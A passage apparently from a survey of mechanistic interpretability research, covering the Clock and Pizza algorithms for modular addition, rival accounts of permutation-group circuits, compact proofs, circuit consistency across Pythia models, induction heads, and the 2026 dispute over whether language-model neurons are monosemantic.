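The Clock algorithm has to multiply values from the two inputs, which attention makes possible. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, studied a transformer with constant attention weights and found that it used a different method, which they called Pizza. This method takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. The midpoint lies either in the direction of half the sum or exactly opposite, so doubling its angle gives the answer:

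| Sum on a 12-hour clock | Angle of the midpoint | Doubled angle | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 2 | 45° | 90°, the position of 3 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 5 | 225° | 450°, the same as 90° | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 | None | None | 0 |

Neurons can approximately double an angle, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$ and two ReLU neurons can produce an absolute value. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is always the centre. For example, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have the same midpoint but different answers. Networks reduce this problem by using several circles.

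The two algorithms produce different logits:

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos w(a+b-c), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos \tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c)$$

The extra factor means that a Pizza network's confidence depends on the distance between the inputs. Zhong and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 59. When they isolated one circle in the network with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits, but the Clock formula, which describes the wrong algorithm for this network, still explained 75%. A good fit is therefore weak evidence for an algorithm until someone compares it with the fit of a rival.

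In a standard transformer, the correct logits depended much less on the distance, and Zhong and colleagues classified the network as a Clock. They then trained many networks with attention weights between constant and fully learned. The Clock became the dominant algorithm above a certain share of learned attention, and this threshold was higher in wider networks. They attribute this to extra width strengthening the linear layers more than attention. Some networks seemed to combine the two algorithms.

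Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clean circles, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The study used a strict threshold, so some of the rest may have used imperfect circles, but others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves.

### Attempts to unify the Clock and the Pizza

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two implementations of one more abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which reconstructs a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. In a network, each frequency narrows the answer to a set of similar candidates,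 and several frequencies together leave only one.

This account is testable, even though it is so general that it might fit almost anything. It predicts that the number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of the modulus in networks that have learned embeddings or more than one hidden layer. McCracken and colleagues confirmed this for MLPs and for both kinds of transformer. They do not know why networks with one hidden layer and fixed inputs use about half as many frequencies as there are numbers.

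Several of the same researchers extended this work in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They downloaded two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained and examined the inputs to the first layer of neurons. In both networks these inputs formed a disc, as they should if the network adds points on a circle, whereas a Clock would have produced a circle. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave nearly the same result, whether their attention was constant or learned, and the researchers concluded that the Clock does not arise naturally in practice.

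This is good evidence that the two networks begin in the same way, but their outputs still differ. Zhong and colleagues found that the logits depended strongly on the distance between the inputs in only one of the networks. Whether the networks run "the same algorithm" therefore depends partly on how much of the computation "algorithm" refers to.

Even the part that the rival explanations share was incomplete for years, although Nanda and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they had fully reverse-engineered the algorithm. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* that earlier work had not fully explained how the neurons combine into a solution. For a simplified network, they prove that each neuron gives a noisy signal and that the errors cancel when the neurons' waves start at evenly spread points. They also show that the random starting weights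 decide each neuron's frequency, because the frequency that starts out strongest and best aligned between the input and output weights outgrows the others. Networks trained from different random seeds can therefore use different frequencies but the same overall method.

### Two accounts of how networks combine permutations

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set whose elements combine in pairs and can each be undone. The 120 ways to shuffle five items form another group. A network can learn to take two shuffles and output the single shuffle equivalent to doing one after the other. There are 14,400 ordered pairs, so researchers can again check them all.

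Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks solve this task with representations. A representation $\rho$ assigns a matrix to each shuffle so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the shuffles. The network would look up the matrices for inputs $a$ and $b$, multiply them, and score each candidate $c$ by

$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big)$$

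The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Here it is largest when the product is the identity matrix, which it is when $c$ is the correct answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is $2\cos w(a+b-c)$, so the Clock is a special case.

The evidence from Chughtai and colleagues looked strong. Two irreducible representations (ones that do not split into smaller parts) explained 85% of the variance in the logits. Keeping only that part of the logits reduced the network's error on test data by 70%. Removing the directions in the neurons' activations that matched the larger representation of the combined shuffle raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, worse than the 4.8 of random guessing.

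"A Toy Model of Universality" reports similar patterns across seven mathematical groups and two architectures, but the choice of representations varied between seeds. The paper takes these results as evidence for "weak universality", in which networks share a family of circuits, and against "strong universality", in which they learn the same circuits every time.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the same setup and reached a different conclusion. They found that each input to a neuron took only a few distinct values, and that shuffles that gave the same value had something in common, such as where they put a certain item. Mathematicians call such sets cosets.

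One of their example neurons detects whether two shuffles in a row put item 5 in place 1. It adds one number for each shuffle:

| Place | Number if the first shuffle puts item 5 here | Number if the second shuffle moves the item here to place 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 |
| 5 | 4 | −4 |

The total is 0 only if both numbers come from the same row, in which case item 5 ends up in place 1. Because ReLU turns negative totals into 0, the network also needs a neuron with the signs reversed. Twenty-five such tests, one for each combination of item and place, are enough to identify any shuffle.

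Stander and colleagues tested this account on 128 networks. Removing the neurons that did not concentrate on cosets left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the networks. Reversing the sign of one shuffle's numbers reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing the signs of both shuffles' numbers kept it at 100%. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value reduced the loss, as they expected, because the network no longer set negative totals to zero. They found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the simplest case, where the matrices are the numbers 1 and −1.

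### Why both accounts passed their own tests

Most of the tests would have given the same result under either account. Coset neurons of the kind in these networks lie within the directions that belong to a representation, so removing those directions disables the network in both cases. Stander and colleagues also proved that a network counting shared cosets can produce logits that correlate with the traces. The observed fit to the logits therefore did not show that the network multiplied matrices.

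The coset experiments had a similar weakness. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated them on a network they knew the coset account could not describe and got results in the same direction. The successful interventions therefore gave the coset account only modest support, although failures could have counted strongly against it.

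Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found a structure that both groups had missed. The representation acts on a finite set of vectors by swapping them around. For the most common representation of the five-item shuffles, the set consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. If $x$ and $y$ are the two inputs, the score for a candidate $z$ is approximately a sum of terms of the form

$$f(z \mid x, y) = -\sum_{\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{v}} \mathbf{u}^{\top} \rho(x^{-1} z y^{-1})\,\mathbf{v}\; \mathrm{ReLU}\big[\mathbf{q}^{\top}(\mathbf{u} - \mathbf{v})\big]$$

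where $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ run through the set and $\mathbf{q}$ is a fixed vector. If $z$ is correct, the matrix is the identity and leaves every vector in place. Pairs with $\mathbf{u} = \mathbf{v}$ then drop out, because the ReLU term is 0. With five evenly spaced vectors of length 1, every other pair has a product of −1/4, so after the minus sign no pair can lower the score. If $z$ is wrong, the matrix moves some vector $\mathbf{v}$ onto a different vector $\mathbf{u}$, which gives a product of 1 and a penalty.

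This structure reconciles the earlier observations about individual neurons. A neuron's weights for one input have this form exactly when they belong to a single irreducible representation and are constant on cosets. The structure also explains why networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another, a question Chughtai and colleagues had left open. The common one needs at least 5 vectors and 25 neurons, while the rarer one needs at least 10 vectors and 100 neurons.

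He, Wang and colleagues (2026) have since supported part of this picture by proving, in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, that training drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation for any finite group. Their proof assumes that the network squares its inputs instead of applying ReLU and is trained on every possible pair. McCracken and colleagues, by contrast, favour the coset account. They conjecture that approximate cosets will explain networks trained on any group, but they have not tested the groups between modular addition and permutations.

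In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) use the dispute to argue for common auditing standards, and say the experimental methods made the two accounts incomparable. Yet both groups used the same task and architecture. They lacked an agreed test of how much of the computation each account explained.

### Scoring explanations with compact proofs

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues used a test of this kind. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues had developed it in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using small transformers that output the largest of several numbers. The test converts an explanation into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the network. Running the network on every input gives its exact accuracy, but this takes the longest and requires no understanding of the network. A good explanation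 should allow a shorter calculation without lowering the guaranteed minimum much.

For the permutation networks, the program works in four steps:

1. It builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It calculates the margin by which the correct answer wins in the idealized network.
3. It calculates the most by which the real network's logits could reduce that margin.
4. It counts the inputs for which the margin is larger than this possible error.

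The real network must be right on those inputs. A false explanation cannot make the guarantee false, because a large difference between the two networks only reduces the number of inputs that count.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues trained 100 networks on the five-item shuffles. Checking every input took 2.20 seconds on average and confirmed an accuracy of 100%. Checks based on the coset account could guarantee only 0% accuracy for every network. Checks based on the sets-of-vectors account took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed 50.4% on average, with nearly 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others. The representation account doesn't explain the multiplication step, so it is not detailed enough to give a useful guarantee.

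Researchers inspected the failures and found that in 45 of the 100 networks, the weights departed from the proposed structure, for example because some pairs of vectors were missing. All the networks still fit the earlier papers' descriptions of single neurons, so these differences became apparent only when researchers tried to prove something about the whole network.

A score of 0% is weaker evidence against an explanation than it seems, because the score depends on how someone translates the informal explanation into a program. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues concede that they may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions when translating the coset account, and they also proposed the account that scored higher. A high score is much harder to dismiss because it is a mathematical guarantee, but it does not prove that the explanation is unique, since a different description of the same weights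 could support an equally good proof.

### How far the lessons reach

The permutation dispute shows that researchers can disagree about how a small network works even when they have complete data. Stander and colleagues had every input, a network with one hidden layer and a mature mathematical theory of the task, and still found the work difficult. Researchers who study language models have none of these advantages. If a removal experiment could not separate two explanations of a permutation network, a similar experiment on a language model deserves no more trust unless its designers can name a rival explanation it would rule out.

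It is also important to study more than one network, because a small change in attention or width altered how networks added numbers, and a proof that worked for one permutation network failed for another with the same architecture and training data. These results do not show how much language models vary, but they make it unsafe to assume there is no variation.

Compact proofs are harder to carry over, because they require a definition of the correct output for every input. The IOI task has one only because researchers wrote the sentence templates, and a guarantee for those templates would not cover other text. Nobody could check the result by running every input either, since GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows more than 10⁷⁰ inputs of just 15 tokens. Gross and colleagues identify a further obstacle that arises even in small networks. The parts of the weights that an explanation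 treats as noise produce errors that accumulate through the calculation, and because a guarantee has to allow for the worst case, these errors can make the guarantee too weak to be useful. They suggest using estimates of typical behaviour instead, which would be easier to obtain but would not be proofs.

We also cannot tell from the toy cases whether rival explanations are more or less common in large models, and the small logic networks studied by Méloux and colleagues don't settle this either. Researchers could use group theory to draw up a short list of plausible algorithms for combining shuffles, but they have no comparable theory for listing the ways a chatbot might come to refuse a request.

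## Comparisons across seeds, sizes and architectures

Toy networks can learn different methods even when they share a task and training data. Language models differ in many more ways, so a finding about one may not hold for others. Trott treats each model as a combination of an architecture, a set of starting weights and a training dataset, and asks which population of such combinations a studied model represents. If researchers find a circuit in GPT-2, for example, he asks which other models are likely to contain it and what would justify that conclusion. Existing models are a poor guide to the range of possible models because their makers built them for particular research or commercial purposes.

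A researcher who only wants to understand one important model can ignore the problem. Trott thinks most researchers in the field have a larger ambition, and that general findings would also save work, since a catalogue of one model's parts would help them study the next. Automated tools might one day analyse every new model from scratch, but researchers would still need a way to tell which of the resulting circuits match.

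### What it means for two models to have the same circuit

A list of heads, such as "layer 3, head 1", says nothing about another model. Neurophysiologists face a similar difficulty with brains, which differ from animal to animal, and they classify cells by features such as gene expression, function, timing and connections. Trott proposes five comparable axes for networks:

| Axis | What the two models share | Example of a claim |
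|---|---|---|
| Functional | Components that do the same job, wherever they are | Both models have heads that copy names |
| Developmental | The point in training at which the components appear | The heads form after about 2 billion tokens |
| Positional | The layer, or the relative depth, of the components | The heads are halfway up the stack |
| Relational | The connections between the components and others | The heads come one layer after the heads that feed them |
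| Configurational | A region or shape in the space of weights or activations | The heads' weights lie in the same region |

In his view, only a functional match is strictly necessary for calling two circuits the same. The other axes describe how closely the circuits resemble each other. They matter because components can do the same job by different methods, as the Clock and Pizza networks do when they add numbers.

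### Heads that attend to the previous token

Trott tried out two of the axes, timing and position, on a very simple component: an attention head that attends to the token just before the current one. He used nine seeds each of Pythia-14M, 70M, 160M and 410M, or 36 models in all, and gave them sentences from ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. If $a_i$ is the attention that a head gives from token $i$ to the one before it, the head's score on a sentence of $n$ tokens is the average

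$$\frac{a_2 + a_3 + \dots + a_n}{n-1}$$

In a four-token sentence, a head that put weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on the preceding token would score 0.8. Trott then followed the highest score in each model through training.

The heads appeared at nearly the same time in all 36 models, after roughly 1,000 training steps or 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the models accounted for 95% of the variation in the highest score. In larger models the heads formed slightly earlier, developed faster and reached higher scores. Their location was much less regular. In Pythia-14M, the strongest heads tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Across model sizes, the heads' positions matched poorly, apart from some tendency towards the middle layers.

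Trott also correlated the training curves of every pair of models. The correlation averaged 0.99 for two seeds of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes, and it was higher between larger models. These figures are limited evidence that the models develop alike, because most of the 16 checkpoints fall within the first 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, before or just as the heads formed. Any two curves that are low at those points and high at the remaining few will correlate strongly. Correlation is also unaffected by differences in height, so a model whose best head peaks at 0.5 can still correlate strongly with one whose best head peaks at 0.9.

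The study measured only where the heads attend. Trott did not test their function, for example by ablating them and checking whether the model's predictions became worse. He also chose the easiest population he could, with one model family, one set of training data and a component that should be useful to almost any language model. Failure here would have cast doubt on whether findings generalize at all, but success doesn't show whether they would do so for more complicated circuits or across models from different makers.

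### Whole circuits across training, size and task

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) compared complete circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over the course of training on 300 billion tokens. The tasks were IOI, subject–verb agreement, gendered pronouns, and "greater-than", in which the model must complete a span of years with a later year. The paper used an automated method at successive stages of training to find the connections that mattered for each task.

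Models of different sizes learned each task after similar numbers of tokens, and the kinds of heads that support it appeared at about the same time. Later in training, some heads stopped doing a job and others took it over, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. Larger models tended to have larger circuits, and a circuit's size could fluctuate considerably without a change in its algorithm. A list of heads can therefore go out of date with further training while a description of the algorithm remains correct. These results are encouraging for anyone who studies small models to understand large ones, and they agree with Trott's finding that the timing of a single kind of head was regular although its position varied.

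The evidence for a shared algorithm is strongest for the IOI task, where the researchers knew from earlier work on GPT-2 small which kinds of heads to look for. Such a search is likely to find those heads if they exist, but it may miss mechanisms that GPT-2 small lacks. Small models could also do the tasks, so the study could not show how large models do things that small ones cannot.

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) asked whether a circuit carries over to a different task. They first found the IOI circuit again in GPT-2 medium, which the original study had examined only briefly. They then compared it with the circuit for Colored Objects, a task in which the prompt lists several objects with their colours and the model must name the colour of one of them. About 78% of the heads in the two circuits were the same.

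GPT-2 medium answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly. The heads that suppress the wrong name in the IOI task were not suppressing the wrong colours. When the researchers adjusted four middle-layer heads to make the circuit behave as it does on IOI, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and later heads changed as expected from the IOI circuit. This intervention is better evidence of a shared circuit than the overlap in heads, because it tested a prediction that could have failed. Still, both tasks require the model to choose one of several items in the prompt and copy it. A circuit for arithmetic or translation might share far fewer heads with IOI.

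### Multiple-choice questions in a 70-billion-parameter model

Both of these studies used models that one researcher could run on modest hardware. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested the same kind of analysis on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, more than 500 times as many as GPT-2 small. They used multiple-choice questions with answers labelled A to D. Chinchilla has to work out which answer is right and then output its letter, and they studied the second step.

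They used activation patching, looked at the heads' attention patterns, and calculated how much each component directly added to each letter's logit. All three methods worked at this scale. They identified a small set of heads and MLP blocks with large direct effects on the answer, including "correct letter" heads, which attend to the label of the right answer and copy it to the output.

The researchers found it harder to establish how these heads recognize the right label. On ordinary questions, they could compress the information the heads used into a few dimensions without loss of performance. Part of that information seemed to represent an item's place in a list, such as "third". When they replaced the labels A to D with random letters, this explanation accounted for only part of the heads' behaviour.

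The ordinary format hides this gap because C is always the third label, so a head that detects the third label behaves exactly like one that detects "C". With random labels, the two behave differently. The Chinchilla study is often cited as evidence that circuit analysis scales, and its methods for locating components did scale. Its account of what those components compute did not fully hold when the four answer letters in the prompt were changed. We can't tell from one model and one task how common this is in large models, but the problem doesn't depend on size, and the same change of format would be a sensible check in a small model.

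### Induction heads

Among components that researchers have found so far, induction heads have the best claim to generality. They continue repeated sequences. If a text has mentioned "Ada Quill" and the name "Ada" comes up again, an induction head raises the logit of "Quill". This takes two heads in different layers:

1. A previous-token head adds information about each token's predecessor, so that "Quill" carries the information that it follows "Ada".
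2. At the second "Ada", the induction head searches for a token that follows "Ada" and attends to "Quill".
3. The induction head copies "Quill" to the output.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports a search for induction heads in 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters. Models with two or more layers developed them during a short period early in training. One-layer models did not develop them, which was expected because an induction head needs the output of a head in an earlier layer.

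Trott judges that induction heads generalize on four of his five axes. They occur in models of many sizes, develop at similar times during training and tend to sit at similar relative depths. They also have the same relation to previous-token heads, but this is true by definition and adds little. He suggests two reasons why they generalize. Their function concerns tokens, the units on which the model works, whereas many proposed circuits are defined by a human concept. It also directly helps predict the next token, which is what training rewards. If this is right, components that serve narrower purposes, such as name movers, should vary more between models.

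The claim about what induction heads are for has held up less well. Olsson and colleagues proposed that, in transformers of any size, these heads might be responsible for most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to use earlier parts of a prompt to improve its later predictions. They measured this ability by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and found that it improved sharply in the same period that the heads formed. In small models without MLP blocks, ablating the heads removed most of the ability. For larger models, the evidence was mainly that the two changes coincided.

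*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function vector (FV) heads, which carry a compact representation of the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate, such as giving the opposite of a word. In 12 language models, the ability to learn a task from a few examples depended mainly on FV heads, especially in the larger models. Some heads are both induction heads and FV heads, so ablating induction heads may remove FV heads as well. When Yin and Steinhardt left the overlapping heads in place, ablating the remaining induction heads impaired this ability much less.

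Yin and Steinhardt also found that many FV heads begin as induction heads and change their function during training. This would explain why the early evidence was so persuasive, because induction heads could appear just when in-context learning improves and later give way to something else. The two papers do not contradict each other outright, since accuracy on a task with a few examples is a different measure from better prediction late in a text, and ablations affect the two differently. The claim that most transformers contain induction heads has held up across sizes and model families, but the claim that these heads drive in-context learning was well supported only in small attention-only networks and weakened when researchers tested it against an alternative in larger models. Yin and Steinhardt add that the share of each kind of head varies with the architecture, which they take as evidence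 against strong forms of universality.

### Whether one image network misled the field

Attention heads are easy to compare partly because the architecture defines them as separate units. It defines neurons as separate units too, but many researchers turned from neurons to SAEs because so many neurons seemed polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses that researchers observe polysemanticity in neurons, and that superposition is one hypothesis about why it happens.

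In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that researchers had adopted the hypothesis based on misread examples. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped produce those examples when he worked at OpenAI. They came from InceptionV1, an early image classifier, and included a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of an interview in MIT Technology Review.

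The other example was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

When he and his colleagues first studied InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. In his new experiments, he retrained the network with later architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. By his count, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were then easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly interpretable. In a small network, one neuron covers many kinds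 of car, while a larger network has separate neurons for particular kinds.

The comparison of sizes is the most informative part. If networks mix unrelated things because they run out of neurons, smaller networks should mix more of them, but Cammarata reports that they form broader categories instead. His results also suggest that researchers mistook a fault in one architecture for a general property of neural networks, which would be a serious failure of external validity. Even if InceptionV1 does not mix unrelated things, language models still might, because they have to represent far more than a network that sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories.

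### How many jobs a neuron has

For language models, Cammarata relies mainly on what he calls preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign counts as a separate "pole" because the two can respond to different things. The audits use the contexts in which a pole is active to judge how many separate jobs it has. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

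He attributes most of the remaining untidiness to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect related things as it develops. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call the combination arbitrary.

The 90% figure depends on several choices, as Cammarata explains. The most important is the minimum activation that counts. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines, so a lower threshold makes it seem to represent more things. The threshold can be a percentile of all activations or a fraction of the strongest one, and the two may select different texts. The figure also depends on what counts as "one thing", for example whether similar idioms in two languages belong together. For strong activations in small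 samples that he examined more closely, Cammarata estimates that about 97% of poles are not arbitrary mixtures.

An audit tool initially attributed some unrelated functions to the *Titanic* neuron. On inspection, the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat", which the tool missed because it used only the preceding text. This correction is plausible, and Cammarata says that closer study of such cases almost always finds something similar. But people are good at finding a connection between two things once they look for one. A useful control would be to mix texts that activate two different neurons, present them to an auditor as texts that activate a single neuron, and measure how often the auditor finds one function that explains them all.

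The earlier estimates were much lower. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a rater scored neurons from a small one-layer model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. In the same year, OpenAI's automated interpretability project used GPT-4 to write explanations for neurons in GPT-2. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, short explanations accounted for more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%.

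The 1.7% and 90% figures come from different tests, so the rise between them does not measure progress on a single scale. The OpenAI project counted an explanation only if it predicted how a neuron's activation rose and fell, whereas Cammarata's audit required the activations to have something in common. A neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to many other things could fail the first test and pass the second. The models and tools also differ, so nobody can say how much each difference contributed to the increase.

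### Testing the neurons of newer models

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, replaces part of the essay's judgement with experiments on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Tigges also led the 2024 study of circuits in Pythia.

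When the researchers ablated the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each forward pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They then traced which earlier components drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped these connections into "modes", or kinds of use. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. This approach avoids some arguments over what counts as one concept, because it groups activations by their role in the computation.

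AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested whether the descriptions were good enough to make predictions. A judge model used the descriptions to distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In another test, a model used the descriptions to simulate strong activations token by token. Replacing an ablated neuron with the simulated values repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a 10-billion-token collection.

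These results are much better evidence than the audit, but the tests differ in difficulty. Random text is an easy comparison because a passage about cookery will rarely be mistaken for one that activates a *Titanic* neuron. Passages about other ships would be harder to tell apart. The simulation is a more demanding test because it has to reproduce the neuron's effect on the model, but it covers only strong activations. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues say that neurons have most of their influence when they activate strongly, and concede that some neurons really are polysemantic.

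The four results side by side show how much the question changed:

| Model | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A one-layer transformer, 2023 | A rater's score, up to 14 | The median neuron scored 0 |
| GPT-2, 2023 | Whether a short explanation captures over half the variance in activation | 1.7% of neurons passed |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Whether a pole has one main job | About 90% of poles did |
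| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 2026 | Whether a description separates activating passages from random text | 95% accuracy |

Cammarata says his team has seen similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3. The companion paper measured one model, and a pseudonymous group has since tried the paper's sparsity test on others. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, November 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models, with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, must keep on each token to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9%. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning they use all their neurons on every token, and six were mixtures of experts.

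In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons, about 14,000 per token, and the largest needed 21.5%, about 286,000. The number rose about sixfold in the Qwen3 family, 2.3-fold in OLMo and 1.4-fold in Granite, over narrower ranges of size. The Qwen model that Goodfire tested also looks less sparse when the count includes the shared expert, a block that processes every token. Goodfire's test left out that block and kept 7.8% of the expert neurons. With it included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or 12% under a single ranking of all the neurons.

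The post's title claims more than these measurements support. A model can need 286,000 neurons on each token even if each has a single clear job, and inneratom-ai has yet to test the 90% claim, although a labelling study is planned. The measurements do show that explaining one prediction takes more work in larger models, even if explaining one neuron does not. They also show that sparsity measured in a mixture of experts is a poor predictor of sparsity in dense models.

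Shone and Dunlap (2026), working at Anthropic, reached conclusions closer to Cammarata's in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct helps produce "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It responds to two unrelated topics, but its output is the same for both. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that facts are spread over many neurons, so researchers usually have to change a large number of them to make a model get a fact wrong. The neurons involved mostly represent related concepts.

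Even if neurons are legible, superposition could still occur elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream, where space is much scarcer. In GPT-2 small, for example, 36,864 neurons write to a stream of only 768 numbers per token. She does not expect superposition in the neurons, partly because having it everywhere would cause too much interference. On this view, Cammarata could be right about neurons, but researchers who study directions in the residual stream would still need SAEs or some other way to separate those directions.

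### What legible neurons would leave unexplained

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* includes comments from several researchers who were not convinced by the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University regards it as little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind calls the work interesting but does not think it changes the overall picture of interpretability much. He also complains that it stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression.

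Potts's "hunch" fairly described the language-model audit in October, but it fits the November experiments less well. Hilton's objection is more lasting. His 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% do not necessarily contradict each other, because a researcher can know what activates a neuron without knowing how thousands of neurons together produce an answer.

Goodfire sells interpretability work and stands to gain if customers believe that models are easy to understand. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's research. However, Cammarata is withdrawing his own best-known examples, which researchers seldom do lightly, and outsiders can repeat Goodfire's tests on open models. They cannot repeat them on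 the leading companies' private models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside those companies knows whether the techniques apply to these models, but expects at least some to transfer.

Cammarata has said that some readers took his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. The IOI circuit gives a sense of how much could remain unexplained, because it failed some of its completeness tests even though Wang and colleagues had assigned a role to every head in it.

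## Whether a circuit survives new samples and other analysis choices

Before asking whether a circuit exists in other models, researchers need to know whether they would find it again in the same model. Repeating the analysis with new prompts for the same task, or with slightly different settings, should select roughly the same parts of the model. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested this and found that it often does not. They argue that a circuit is an estimate from a limited sample, like the result of an opinion poll, and that researchers should report its uncertainty.

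### From scores to a circuit

Most automated methods look for important connections between components. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections. The method scores each connection on each prompt, averages the scores over a dataset and keeps the connections that pass a cutoff. For a connection $e$, a clean prompt $x$ and a corrupted prompt $x'$, the score is

$$S(e, x, x') = Y\big(x, M_e(x')\big) - Y\big(x, M_e(x)\big)$$

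Here $M_e$ is the signal the connection carries, and $Y$ is the output measure, such as the logit difference. The first term comes from a patched run and the second from an ordinary one. If the patch lowers the logit difference from 3 to 2, the score is −1.

Exact scores for GPT-2 small on just 100 prompts would take about 6.5 million runs. Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids this by using the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when a signal changes slightly. One pass backwards through the network gives the gradients for all the connections, and EAP multiplies each by the difference between the two signals:

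$$S(e, x, x') \approx \big(M_e(x') - M_e(x)\big) \cdot \nabla Y(x)$$

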